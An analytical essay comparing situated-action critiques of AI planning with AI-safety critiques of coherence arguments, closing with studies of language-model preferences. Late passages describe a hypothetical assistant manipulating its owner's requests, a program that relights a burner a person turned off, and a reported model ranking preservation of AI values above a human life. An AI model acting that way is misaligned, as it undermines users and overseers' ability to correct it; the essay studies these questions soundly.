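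Agre and Chapman suggest that people use their own plans in the same way. This explains how plans can be so short, but it assumes the user can already do most of the task. Pengi was not a test of the idea, because it didn't use plans. Agre and Chapman accept that many activities require plans, and that a harder version of Pengo might too.

### A robot in three layers

Rodney Brooks, another researcher at MIT, built robots that wandered around ordinary offices. He divided one robot's control system into layers, as Vera and Simon (1993) explain in *Situated Action*. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the second makes it wander, and the third makes it explore. All three work at the same time, and no part of the robot holds a complete picture of the office.

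Suppose the third layer has sent the robot toward something at the far end of a corridor, and a person steps into its path.

1. The robot's sonar measures the distance to nearby objects in every direction, once a second. One small program looks for anything straight ahead, finds the person and stops the wheels.
2. Another program treats every object as if it were pushing the robot away, and adds up the pushes. If the person pushes the robot to the right with a strength of 4 and the right-hand wall pushes it to the left with a strength of 1, the total is 3 to the right.
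3. If the total is above a set threshold, the robot turns in that direction. While it is doing so, the lowest layer can ignore messages from the layers above.
4. Once the robot is clear of the person, the total falls below the threshold, and the third layer's heading takes effect again.

The robot has gone around a person without a route or a map. Brooks's strategy was to get a simple layer working in the real world and then add another, and he hoped his robots would reach the intelligence of an insect by 1990. Vera and Simon, writing a few years later, knew of no report that he had succeeded. They also mention an earlier group of indoor robots, similar to Brooks's, that failed badly when their designers took them outdoors.

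Although these machines didn't depend on a long list of facts, Dreyfus later complained that such systems neither learned nor grasped the significance of what they were responding to. This is a strong objection to Pengi. Pengi treats an ice cube as something to kick because Agre and Chapman wired the circuit that way. If the game's designer added ice cubes that exploded, Pengi would keep kicking them until someone rewired it. Its builders, like the designers of STRIPS, had decided in advance what could matter.

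Pengi's builders largely agreed. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) thought the best criticisms of Pengi were that it worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't recognize some kinds of novelty. He expected that a program able to learn skills from practice might overcome all three limitations, but Pengi provided no evidence of this. Agre said that Pengi didn't understand what it was doing, though he added that no computer ever had to any significant degree.

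### A response for every situation

Matthew Ginsberg, a researcher at Stanford, thought this approach would fail on larger problems. In *Universal Planning*, he attacked what Marcel Schoppers had called universal plans, which specify an action for every situation an agent could be in. He counted Pengi as an approximate universal plan.

Suppose a robot has three sensors, each of which is either on or off. It can be in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations. If it only has to decide whether to act or wait, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible universal plans. With n sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, and the number of plans is 2 raised to that power. There are far fewer small circuits than this, so most plans need a large circuit. For a robot with g gates, n sensors and a actions, Ginsberg calculates that the number of circuits is at most

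16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ

There are 16 types of two-input gate, and each of the 2g + a connections can come from any gate or sensor. If we set the resulting number of possible circuits equal to the number of plans for a robot with one action, we get the approximate number of gates that most plans need.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 20 million |

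Ginsberg accepted planning for likely contingencies and thought an approximate plan was reasonable for a video game. But he objected to relying on stored responses for tasks where it helps to stop and think. Suppose someone is trying to stack two blocks, and a baby keeps moving the first block while they fetch the second. The person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The best choice could depend on whose baby it is, and it would be hard to store the right response to every such fact in advance.

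Chapman replied that the same calculation would prove vision impossible, since the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The calculation applies to arbitrary plans, and most real tasks aren't arbitrary. For example, a robot with 20 sensors might need to stop whenever its bumper sensor is on. A single wire can implement this plan for about a million situations.

Ginsberg had proposed a test case of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake." The letters can go in 9! = 362,880 orders, and a universal plan would need an action for every arrangement of the blocks. In one day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that solves the more general problem of copying any stack of blocks. He demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and its circuit had only 152 gates.

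Blockhead puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and finds another block with the same letter. It moves a second marker from that block to the top of whatever is on it. Blockhead then moves the top block to the table, and repeats this until the block it needs is clear. It puts that block in place, moves the first marker up one block and starts again. It never identifies the blocks it clears away, so it treats all arrangements that differ only in those blocks as the same.

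This defeats Ginsberg's argument as a general objection, because a huge number of situations doesn't always require a huge circuit. But Chapman, not the program, discovered which differences Blockhead could safely ignore. The baby is a harder case because nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. Chess may instead be hard because, as Ginsberg argues, moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move.

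Planners have a similar problem, since Chapman showed that the search for a plan can also become impossibly large. Both methods need a world with enough structure to keep the work manageable. Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) treated the choice between them as a trade of space for time, because stored responses take up memory but save an agent from working out what to do. Chapman thought Pengi's design was good for getting around in the world but not for solving problems.

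### Canoes and bulldozers

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, defended planning in a different way. Simon was one of the AI researchers whose work Dreyfus had evaluated for RAND. Vera and Simon thought the critics were attacking a kind of plan that hardly anyone used.

Suchman wrote that someone about to take a canoe through rapids may plan a course, but effectively abandons the plan once in the water and relies on skill. Vera and Simon answer that a canoeist who expects to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out. A good plan, they say, includes a broad path and some ways to return to it after avoiding a rock, and it keeps the canoe away from places where only a quick reaction could save it. They argue that most plans are strategies like this, in which each action depends on the latest information.

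Two systems show how this can work. Phoenix controls simulated bulldozers that fight forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Each bulldozer has reflexes that make it flee when the fire gets too close, while a slower program makes plans, such as having two bulldozers meet on one side of the fire. If the wind changes and one of them flees, the planner detects this at its next routine check and plans new actions. Phoenix's designers didn't believe that reflexes alone could coordinate such a meeting.

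In one version of Navlab, a driverless vehicle, a neural network that had learned from a human driver kept the vehicle on the road. The network couldn't choose which turns to take to reach a destination, so a separate program with a map did that. Navlab completed a half-mile suburban route with three intersections at 8 to 10 miles per hour, and later drove at more than 40 miles per hour on a highway. Navlab's drive is good evidence against Chapman's 1989 claim that combinations of planners and reactive systems have the worst features of both.

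However, Vera and Simon make their case easier by defining plans broadly. If a plan is any strategy that selects each action based on the current situation, then Pengi's circuit is a plan too. Agre had already considered this idea, and thought it stretched the word so far "as to border on uselessness." Navlab's route is a plan in a narrower sense, because it specifies a turn before the vehicle reaches the corner, and Pengi has nothing equivalent.

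### Is the bee a symbol?

Vera and Simon also argue that Pengi and Brooks's robots are symbol systems, which some of the critics said could not explain everyday action. They define a symbol as a pattern that stands for something and that a system can compare with other patterns. A symbol system stores such patterns in memory, forms them from sensory input, and uses them to produce actions. Symbols don't have to be words, and the system needn't be conscious of them.

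Vera and Simon use the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to show that a symbol system can act without a plan. Three disks of different sizes are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The usual program breaks the problem into smaller ones and keeps a list of unfinished goals. Vera and Simon describe another program that chooses each move using only the current positions of the disks. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on C. If other disks block that move, it tries to move the largest of them to the remaining peg, and repeats this step until it finds a legal move.

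At the start, the large disk should go to C, but the medium disk is on top of it. The medium disk should go to B, but the small disk is on top of that, so the small disk has to go to C. That move is legal, so the program makes it and checks the disks again. The medium disk still blocks the large one, but can now go to B. The small disk is then in the way on C, so it goes to B too, and the large disk can move to C. Three more moves finish the puzzle. If someone rearranges the disks halfway through, the program continues from the new arrangement.

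The program contains symbols for "the largest disk not on the goal peg" and "the largest blocking disk," which can refer to different disks at different times. Vera and Simon see no difference in kind between these and the-bee-that-is-chasing-me. They point out that if a symbol always had to refer to the same object, ordinary expressions such as "that bee" and "she" wouldn't be symbols either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Pengi has no representations. Agre called deictic representation a theory of representation, so he and Vera and Simon disagreed mostly about what kind of representations Pengi had.

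The journal *Cognitive Science* published several responses in the same issue, including *The Symbolic Worldview* (Agre, 1993) and *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (Suchman, 1993). James Greeno, who also responded with Joyce Moore, had previously argued that the formal knowledge people learn at school often doesn't turn into useful skills. In a well-known example from this debate, a person needed three-quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Instead of multiplying the fractions, the person measured out half a cup, spread it into a circle and cut away a quarter. Vera and Simon had replied that this is a serious problem for teachers, but that the person's knowledge of cheese and circles could still be symbolic.

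William Clancey (1993), in a response also called *Situated Action*, argued that their definition is too broad. It puts vending machines, cats and people in the same category, he said, so calling something a symbol system no longer explains much or helps anyone design a better robot. This is a weaker charge than saying the definition excludes nothing. The definition excludes a falling stone, which doesn't store or compare patterns, but it arguably includes a vending machine, which distinguishes between coins and records how much money someone has put in.

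Pengi is a borderline symbol system, because the definition requires a memory and Pengi has little more than six markers and the results of the last cycle. If that is enough memory, nearly any machine with sensors and a little storage is a symbol system. In that case, calling Pengi one is correct but explains very little about how it chooses its moves.

Clancey proposes a more useful distinction, between what an observer can interpret as a symbol and what the system itself interprets. Vera and Simon had used DNA as an example of symbols without consciousness. Clancey answers that a scientist can read DNA as a code, but the organism doesn't interpret it as meaning anything. Likewise, "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" is a label that Pengi's builders put on a wire, and Pengi can't ask what the label means or use it to describe a new kind of bee, whereas people do both with words. Clancey doesn't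 reject plans or symbolic models of behavior, but he denies that a model's success shows that the brain contains the model's symbols.

### What the coffee maker hides

Pengi showed that an agent can behave in an orderly, goal-directed way without a plan. The two Tower of Hanoi programs show this more precisely. Both solve the three-disk puzzle in the same seven moves, so someone who only watched couldn't tell which one was keeping a list of goals. Moving a disk would reveal the difference, because the program that relies on its list never looks at the pegs and would lose track of where the disks are.

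It doesn't follow that people work like Pengi. Vera and Simon report that beginners at the Tower of Hanoi often look for the next move as their second program does, but tend to start planning as they become more skilled, moving whole stacks of disks at a time. If planning were mainly for beginners and for moments when a skill breaks down, we would expect the opposite. But this evidence comes from a single, unusually orderly puzzle.

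Pengi also never had to deal with anything it couldn't see, because the whole board was always on the screen. Jill Larkin built a program that makes coffee by looking at what needs doing next, and she also studied the mistakes people make at the same kind of task. According to Vera and Simon, 70 of the 100 coffee-making mistakes she observed happened because something important was out of sight, such as whether the pot was already full. Pengi's circuit has nowhere to store the fact that someone filled the pot a minute ago. Agre accepted that people remember things and that other activities would require a machine with more memory.

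## Where the two critiques agree and where they part

Critics of coherence arguments and critics of the planning model seem to agree on several things. Both warn that a description can fit an action without having produced it. Both doubt that an agent always faces a set of options it can rank. And both describe systems that act competently without pursuing an explicit goal. But this agreement is only partly real, because the two groups use words such as "option" and "goal" differently.

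Cooking an ordinary dinner is enough to test the two critiques. A cook gets home at six, with a friend due at eight and no shopping done. The kitchen has six eggs, half a cabbage, some stale bread and a piece of cheese. The cook slices the cabbage and starts frying it, finds mold on the cheese and saves the good part, then notices that the bread would soak up beaten egg. At eight they eat a savory bread pudding, which the cook hadn't thought of at six.

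### Why bread pudding?

An economist could say that the cook maximized a utility function that ranks bread pudding above everything else the cook could have made. A designer of planning programs could say that the cook carried out a plan to fry, soak and bake. Both descriptions fit, but Shah's argument implies that some utility function would rank the dinner first whatever the cook had made, even if it was burnt. Suchman might have pointed out that nobody could have written down the plan until the cook had made most of the decisions in it.

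Watching the cook for longer doesn't solve the problem. AI researchers who infer people's preferences from their choices usually allow for mistakes. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the most common model makes the probability of choosing an option c proportional to

exp(β × EU(c))

where β measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option.

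Suppose the cook makes bread pudding three times as often as an omelet. The model fits if pudding's utility is higher by 1.1 and β is 1, since exp(1.1) is about 3. It fits just as well if the omelet's utility is higher by 1.1 and β is −1, which would mean that the cook likes omelets better but tends to pick the worse dish. This is implausible, but the record of dinners doesn't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favoring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out either.

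Names can hide the same problem, since calling a number "utility" doesn't show that anything wants it. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) recalls that wartime devices for aiming guns inspired the founders of AI, because people could describe such a device as pursuing goals and anticipating the future. Programmers later gave their symbols names like REASON, DECIDE and GOAL, but Agre thought the relationship between these symbols and the words' ordinary meanings was "suggestive at best."

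However, utility functions and plans fail as explanations for nearly opposite reasons. Shah's function covers all of the behavior, but nobody can write it down before knowing that behavior. A plan fails because it omits most of the details, although people can write it in advance and then depart from it. If the cook had written "omelet" on the kitchen calendar that morning, the friend could have pointed out that dinner wasn't an omelet. Dinner couldn't depart from Shah's function, because Shah would have built the function to fit it. People also consult their plans and argue about them, which nobody does with Shah's function.

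The likeness is even weaker if, as Grace argued for AI Impacts, coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs. If the cook wanted an omelet and got distracted, the evening went wrong by the cook's own standards, even though some utility function ranks the pudding first. A utility function can therefore be a claim about an agent's internal states, which evidence about those states could disprove. Shah's objection applies to functions fitted to behavior alone.

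The two critics agree that we can learn what produced an action only by looking inside the agent or by changing its circumstances and seeing what it does. They are right, but scientists in most fields would accept this rule, so sharing it doesn't make the two critiques closely related.

### The omelet and the picnic

Suppose the cook can't rank bread pudding and an omelet, and still can't after adding a little cheese to the omelet. The cook has a preferential gap. But to find the gap, someone had to present the two dishes as options and identify a slightly better version of one of them. Bread pudding wasn't an option for the cook at six o'clock, and became one when the cook saw the bread and the eggs together.

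Dreyfus's claim that some things matter before any deliberation is about this earlier stage. The two problems can occur separately. A cook could have a complete ranking of every dish in the world and never think of bread pudding. Another could think of it at once but be unable to choose between it and an omelet. So a gap is a limit on ranking well-defined options that the agent already has.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* comes closer to Dreyfus than Thornley does, because it treats people as constructing their preferences from reasons and values. In one example, a person must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. In the paper's model, the person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs the standards against each other as far as possible, which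 may not settle how the options compare, and finally decides. But the model starts from a given set of options, so it doesn't cover how the person came to consider emigrating, which may have been the hardest part.

A decision theorist had already worried about where options come from. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes Leonard Savage's theory as needing three things: states of the world that the agent can't control, consequences, and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. According to Jeffrey's *Savage's Omelet* (1977), Savage's book uses only one example, in which someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl and a sixth lies unbroken beside it. Savage allows three acts.

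| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet | Five-egg omelet |

Suppose each egg in the finished omelet is worth 1, washing the saucer subtracts 0.5, and the egg is rotten with probability r. Then breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected value of 6(1 − r), breaking it into the saucer 5.5 − r, and throwing it away 5. The cook should use the bowl if r is below 10 percent, use the saucer if r is between 10 and 50 percent, and throw the egg away if r is higher.

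The calculation is easy because Savage has already chosen which options to consider, which is the part that interested Dreyfus. The egg must, "for some reason," go into the omelet or go to waste, so the cook can't keep it for breakfast. Savage admits that limiting the choice to three acts may oversimplify it. A real cook could also check the date on the box or see whether the egg floats. Each would add a row to the table, and Savage's axioms don't determine when the table is complete.

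Savage knew this and restricted the theory to what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs he used. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has bridges you can't cross until you come to them. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son quotes his father as saying that even planning a picnic or playing chess by this method is "utterly beyond our power."

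Many later users of the theory have ignored the restriction. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern followers treat Savage's method as the rational way to choose in all circumstances, although Savage had called this "preposterous." *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* calls the dangers of using small-world methods on large-world problems "Savage's problem." Savage tried to develop different ideas for large worlds in the second half of his book, but most people who know of the attempt consider it a failure.

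Savage's two examples, chess and a picnic, are large for different reasons, so the limit he found from inside decision theory only partly matches the one Dreyfus found from outside it. Chess has definite pieces and rules, so a complete list of possible games exists in principle but is too long to use. A faster computer helps with that, and Dreyfus thought of chess as an artificial world, the kind that suits a computer. A picnic has no such list, because a wasp, a locked gate or a guest's new diet may turn out to matter, and a faster computer doesn't help anyone decide what to include.

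Coherence critics have mostly written about the kind of difficulty found in chess. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can work out in a practical amount of time which choices would satisfy the axioms. Suppose a traveller values a road network only if some route through all its towns costs less than a certain amount. The traveller knows all the options, but checking them could take far too long.

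### Which eggs are the same egg?

Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* probably comes closer to Dreyfus's problem than anything else in AI safety. Because the theorems don't specify which states of the world to group together, Ngo proposed giving up formal coherence as a way to predict behavior. He preferred to ask how goal-directed a system is, since that question is more openly subjective. In Dreyfus's terms, anyone who applies the theorems to real behavior relies on a background that the theorems don't contain.

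A fixed rule for grouping states wouldn't be enough, because what matters depends on the situation. If the cook tastes the cabbage and puts the spoon back, the kitchen is almost unchanged, but the cook now knows that the dish needs salt. Ngo makes this point about exploration in general, where a few bits of new information can be extremely valuable. He later added that beliefs give an observer yet more freedom, because the observer can always find some beliefs that make a series of actions reasonable. Someone who throws away six good eggs, for example, may have been certain they were rotten.

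Ngo has since added a note saying he is no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, one based on states and one on histories, although he stands by the broad argument.

A reader of the essay proposed rescuing the theorems by grouping histories according to features that might affect the processes that shape agents, such as training or a developer's tests. These processes are unlikely to distinguish one random sequence of robot twitches from another, so both sequences would count as the same outcome, and no utility function could favor exactly one of them. This gives the theorems something to rule out. Shah's answer to this kind of argument was that it relies on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence then adds little.

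The proposal also shows how different Ngo's problem is from Dreyfus's. In Ngo's problem, an observer has to decide which differences count when judging someone else's behavior, and can often do so by asking the cook or by looking at how a developer trained the machine. Dreyfus's problem is how the cook notices that the stale bread matters while there is still time to use it. The cook could fail to notice even if the observer had grouped the states perfectly.

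Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, give a mathematical test for when an agent can ignore a difference. They use the word "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customary activities that go on in it. A cat and a person can share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds, because cupboards and windowsills matter to them in different ways. Let s′ be a full description of the kitchen and let π(s′) be a simpler one that omits some details. The simpler description works if, for every action a′ in the full kitchen, there is a matching action a in the simplified kitchen such that

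π(a′(s′)) = a(π(s′))

Acting and then leaving out the details must give the same result as leaving out the details and then acting. If all six eggs are good, "one egg is broken" describes the result well enough, whichever egg the cook breaks. If one egg is rotten and the simpler description calls them all "unbroken," the description fails this test, because breaking an egg into the bowl may or may not ruin the omelet. The cook then needs a way to tell the eggs apart, such as breaking each one into a saucer first.

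This test is more exact than anything in Dreyfus or Ngo, but it doesn't determine what is relevant. A description that treats every state of the kitchen as the same also passes. The test shows whether a simplification is safe for predicting certain results, but someone still has to decide which results are worth predicting.

### A cook with no memory

Agre and Horswill also wrote Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook and stores no plan. At each step it does the following:

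1. It chooses a food that is already cooking.
2. It looks up the action that takes this food to its next state. An unbroken egg needs breaking, a broken one needs beating, and a beaten one needs heating.
3. It chooses the tools for that action. If they are clean, it acts. If not, it cleans one of them.

In one run, Toast had to make an omelet, two pancakes and a slice of toast, set the table and clean up. While the butter melted for the omelet, it put bread in the toaster. While the bread toasted, it began setting the table. When the toaster popped, it buttered the toast and then went back to the omelet. It chose its actions using only information in the kitchen. For example, it could tell from a half-cooked egg what had to happen next.

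The Toast program depends on an orderly kitchen. Cooks can wash a whisk and use it again, an egg goes through its stages in a fixed order, and any egg will do for an omelet. Small changes to the program also matter, because if it picked an uncooked egg at random every time, it might keep starting new eggs without finishing any. Agre and Horswill don't claim that people could live entirely the way Toast operates, but they argue that when people do think hard, familiar and reliable surroundings have already simplified most of the task.

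Toast has goals, so it doesn't support Shah's view that a system can be competent without being goal-directed, even though it works without a plan. Customers order dishes, and in the formal model a goal is a set of states that the program has to reach. If someone replaced a beaten egg with an unbroken one, Toast would break the new egg and carry on. Suchman's photocopier users also had a goal, since they wanted copies, but Shah's randomly twitching robot has none.

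Competence without an explicit goal is therefore the weakest of the three similarities. The builders of Pengi and Toast mean that the program has no stored plan, while Shah means that the system doesn't flexibly pursue an outcome. The difference matters for safety, because a system with no stored plan can still undo what people do. Suppose a program like Toast had a rule to light the burner whenever a half-cooked egg sat on a cold one. If someone turned the burner off to stop it, the program would light the burner again, without representing the person or the attempt to stop it. But it would have no response if someone took away the matches, unless its designers had planned for that too.

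*Contra "Strong Coherence"* is closer to the situated critics on this point because it makes values depend on context, though it calls this low-confidence speculation. Our cook might care about waste when looking at the stale bread and about the friend when looking at the clock. This plausibly describes what motivates the cook that evening, but Suchman would still have wanted to know how the cook recognized what to do with the bread.

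### Proofs, recordings and forecasts

The two groups also argue from different kinds of evidence. The theorem premise covers every agent, so Thornley could challenge it with one imaginary agent that owns an egg and wants an album. A counterexample like this can show that an argument fails, but not how many real systems resemble the example. Xerox could not have learned from a theorem that users would load their pages one at a time, so Suchman had to film people. A recording cannot refute von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and it shows how something went wrong once without showing that the failure was inevitable.

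In the cook's case, the coherence critique is about whether someone who can't rank pudding and an omelet could always avoid trading down. A proof can settle that without describing any actual cooking, but the ethnographic critique depends on such details. Tenenberg (2025), in *An ethnography of reason*, applies ethnography to following a written recipe, with a first-person account of what the cook perceives and does. Even a recipe, about as explicit as a plan for dinner can be, has to be followed by someone who can recognize the things it mentions.

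The maximizer is a standard and the planner is a mechanism, but Agre describes how a standard can become a mechanism. Descartes wrote rules for how people ought to think, and the same rules would describe how a perfect reasoner does think. The founders of AI identified with Descartes, and the computer let them build machines that ran on rules for good reasoning.

The coherence argument similarly moves from axioms for rational preferences to a forecast about capable machines. But the forecast is only that the machines' choices will fit a utility function, not that the machines will contain one. The critics therefore object to different steps. Thornley and Bales doubt that a capable machine has to satisfy the axioms, whereas Dreyfus and Suchman doubted that a tidy description of good reasoning could also be the mechanism that produces it. Someone could accept either objection and reject the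 other.

They also differ about how capable machines can become. Shah and Thornley assume that AI systems may become extremely capable and ask what follows. Dreyfus doubted that programs based on explicit rules could handle ordinary situations, and Agre came to believe that AI was "misguided and stuck." A capable machine therefore doesn't count against Thornley's argument, which is about such machines. Whether it counts against Dreyfus's depends on whether it was built on explicit rules.

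Agre was more generous than this verdict suggests. He thought the objection that programs don't "really" reason or plan could miss the point, because AI was committed more to a method than to any particular theory. He expected every mechanism to prove inadequate in the long run, but thought building one revealed problems and helped researchers design the next.

The conclusions about danger have least in common. Coherence critics want to know whether a system will seek power or resist shutdown, and some of them hope to use incomplete preferences to prevent it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss an assistant whose reward depends on the state of the world s and on a context c, such as the user's current instruction. Its total utility is

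U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + …

A system that seems to do whatever its user asks may still have a reason to influence what the user asks for. For example, if a kitchen assistant gets 10 for making toast on request and 4 for making bread pudding, it has a reason to talk its owner into asking for toast. One proposal, following Thornley, is to give the system preferential gaps between different sequences of instructions, so that it would do each task well without trying to influence which task it gets.

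This proposal treats the context as one more variable in the formula. Suchman's study shows that a machine can fail before the formula applies, because it can't detect which context it is in. The photocopier in the study couldn't detect that its users had moved on from the bound journal to loose sheets, so rewarding the right behavior in each context would not have helped.

Suchman's study is therefore about machines that misunderstand people without anyone noticing. Agre worried about institutions. Designers often begin by representing the work people do at a site, and the computer then reorganizes the work to match. He called this "a kind of imperialism." A restaurant that recorded our cook's work as a list of steps might leave out the improvising and then hire and pay people according to the list. This could happen even if the machine had no goals.

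| | Critique of coherence arguments | Situated critique |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A standard for preferences, used as a forecast | A mechanism for producing action |
| Main evidence | Proofs and counterexamples | Observation, lived experience and working programs |
| Trouble with descriptions made afterward | A utility function can fit anything | A plan leaves out most of what people do |
| Trouble with options | An agent may be unable to rank them | An agent first has to notice what matters |
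| Competence without | The pursuit of an outcome | A stored plan |
| Capable machines | Possible, perhaps soon | Doubtful with the methods of the time |
| Main worry | Whether systems will seek power or resist shutdown | Whether machines misread people and reshape their work |

### Who has connected them

The texts show several links, but most are within one tradition. The best documented is the influence of phenomenology and anthropology on computer programs. Agre recalls reading a great deal of phenomenology as a graduate student and says that philosophy, literary theory and anthropology influenced his technical work. Agre and Horswill took the term "lifeworld" from the phenomenological sociology of Alfred Schutz and Thomas Luckmann.

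The same paper connects situated AI with an older criticism of the maximizer. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Herbert Simon rejected classical economics' assumption of rational choice, because people in organizations can't know or calculate enough to make fully rational decisions. He argued that organizations succeed anyway because they divide the labor, direct information to the people who need it and provide fixed procedures. Agre and Horswill thought that AI had since neglected Simon's idea that surroundings can make limited minds good enough. Their kitchen makes up for Toast's limits in roughly the way Simon's organization makes up for an employee's.

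*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites Simon's work on the limits of human rationality. He is therefore an ancestor of both critiques, even though he defended planning and symbols against the situated critics in 1993. The paper cites Shah, Ngo, Thornley and Savage as well, but nothing by Dreyfus, Suchman, Agre, Brooks or Chapman, which is surprising given its stress on context and social roles.

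Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to researchers using reward functions to represent goals and intentions. As better-suited alternatives, they mention writing goals as logical specifications, for which they cite the 1971 paper on STRIPS, and treating intentions as partial plans. These are the kind of representation that the situated critique attacked.

David Chapman, who wrote Pengi with Agre, later wrote essays on the limits of formal rationality. His interests therefore overlap with both traditions, but that doesn't show that Shah, Ngo or Thornley drew on his work.

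A more recent line of AI safety research resembles the situated critique but concerns a different source of trouble. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Standard theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei, who plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his mind. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, is much smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff.

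One problem is that Emmy is too small to store an accurate model of even one possible world, while the usual method of learning from evidence starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules some of them out. This is a much worse version of Savage's problem with chess.

Another problem is that her own choice is a fact about the world. Suppose she can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is certain she will take the $5. To compare the two by the usual formula, she has to calculate what to expect given that she takes the $10, which means dividing by the probability that she takes it, which is zero. *Embedded Agency* describes simple logical agents that go wrong in a similar way. They take the $5 because they have proved that taking the $10 would get them nothing. The proof is valid because they don't take the $10, and a false statement implies anything.

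Agre and Horswill also used the word "embedding," though this is not evidence of influence. They used it for an agent's place among customs, habitual routes and social roles, whereas Emmy's difficulties would arise for any physical thing that reasons about a world containing it, even one that lived alone and had no customs. *Embedded Agency* aims for a theory that would explain Emmy as clearly as existing mathematics explains Alexei, while Suchman wanted to study particular people at work.

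One of Emmy's problems does come close to Dreyfus's. *Embedded Agency* calls it an ontological crisis, in which an agent discovers that its goal is stated in terms that don't match the real world. The driver locked out of a car outside the supermarket faces a mild version when they realize that "get the keys out" was the wrong way to describe what they needed. People redefine their goals like this all the time, and *Embedded Agency* lists how to do it as a major open problem.

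## What trained AI systems show

Researchers can test parts of both critiques on large language models. Nobody programs a utility function into them, so if their choices fit one, training must have produced the fit. The models also handle situations that no programmer described in advance, which Dreyfus and Suchman thought the machines of their time could not do.

### A kayak or a carbon tax

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether more capable language models have more coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, the United States adopting a carbon tax, or global poverty falling by 10 percent. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they used both orders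 because some models favored one letter. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose the most informative ones to ask about.

A model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Mazeika and colleagues therefore treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

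where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84 percent of the time.

The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit better in larger models. Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models, and in the largest, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 percent. The value that larger models gave a lottery was closer to the average value of its prizes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

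The coherence argument predicts this trend but probably doesn't explain it, since nobody had exploited these models with circular trades and then trained them to avoid the loss. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' utilities resemble each other because the models share training text. The same text may have made those utilities orderly, since most people who write about money and poverty want more money and less poverty.

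The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how decisively a model chose, but an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes also has complete preferences. When a model picked "A" whichever outcome came first, they counted this as a 50-50 split and interpreted it as indifference. This interpretation helped their utilities predict other choices, but a preferential gap could produce the same split. To tell the two apart, someone would have to add a little money to one outcome and see whether the model then preferred it, as an indifferent agent would.

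### When the question changes

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using two rating scales. The model again valued lives unequally on a four-point scale that forced it to favor one side, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale that included a neutral answer.

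For these pairs, then, the model gave a ranking only when it wasn't allowed to decline. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that a model might deny such a preference if asked directly. The neutral answer may be what the model was trained to give, but that doesn't make the forced answer more genuine, because no lives depended on either answer.

Superficial changes in wording seem to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the option labels and inserted the questions into long software logs. The utilities they fitted for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed.

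In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no task. They used 50 outcomes of the original type and collected 122,500 answers from each model.

The order of outcomes stayed broadly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But on average, 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. How much more one outcome was worth than another also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of utilities across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. In three of the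 other contexts, it didn't do so for any region.
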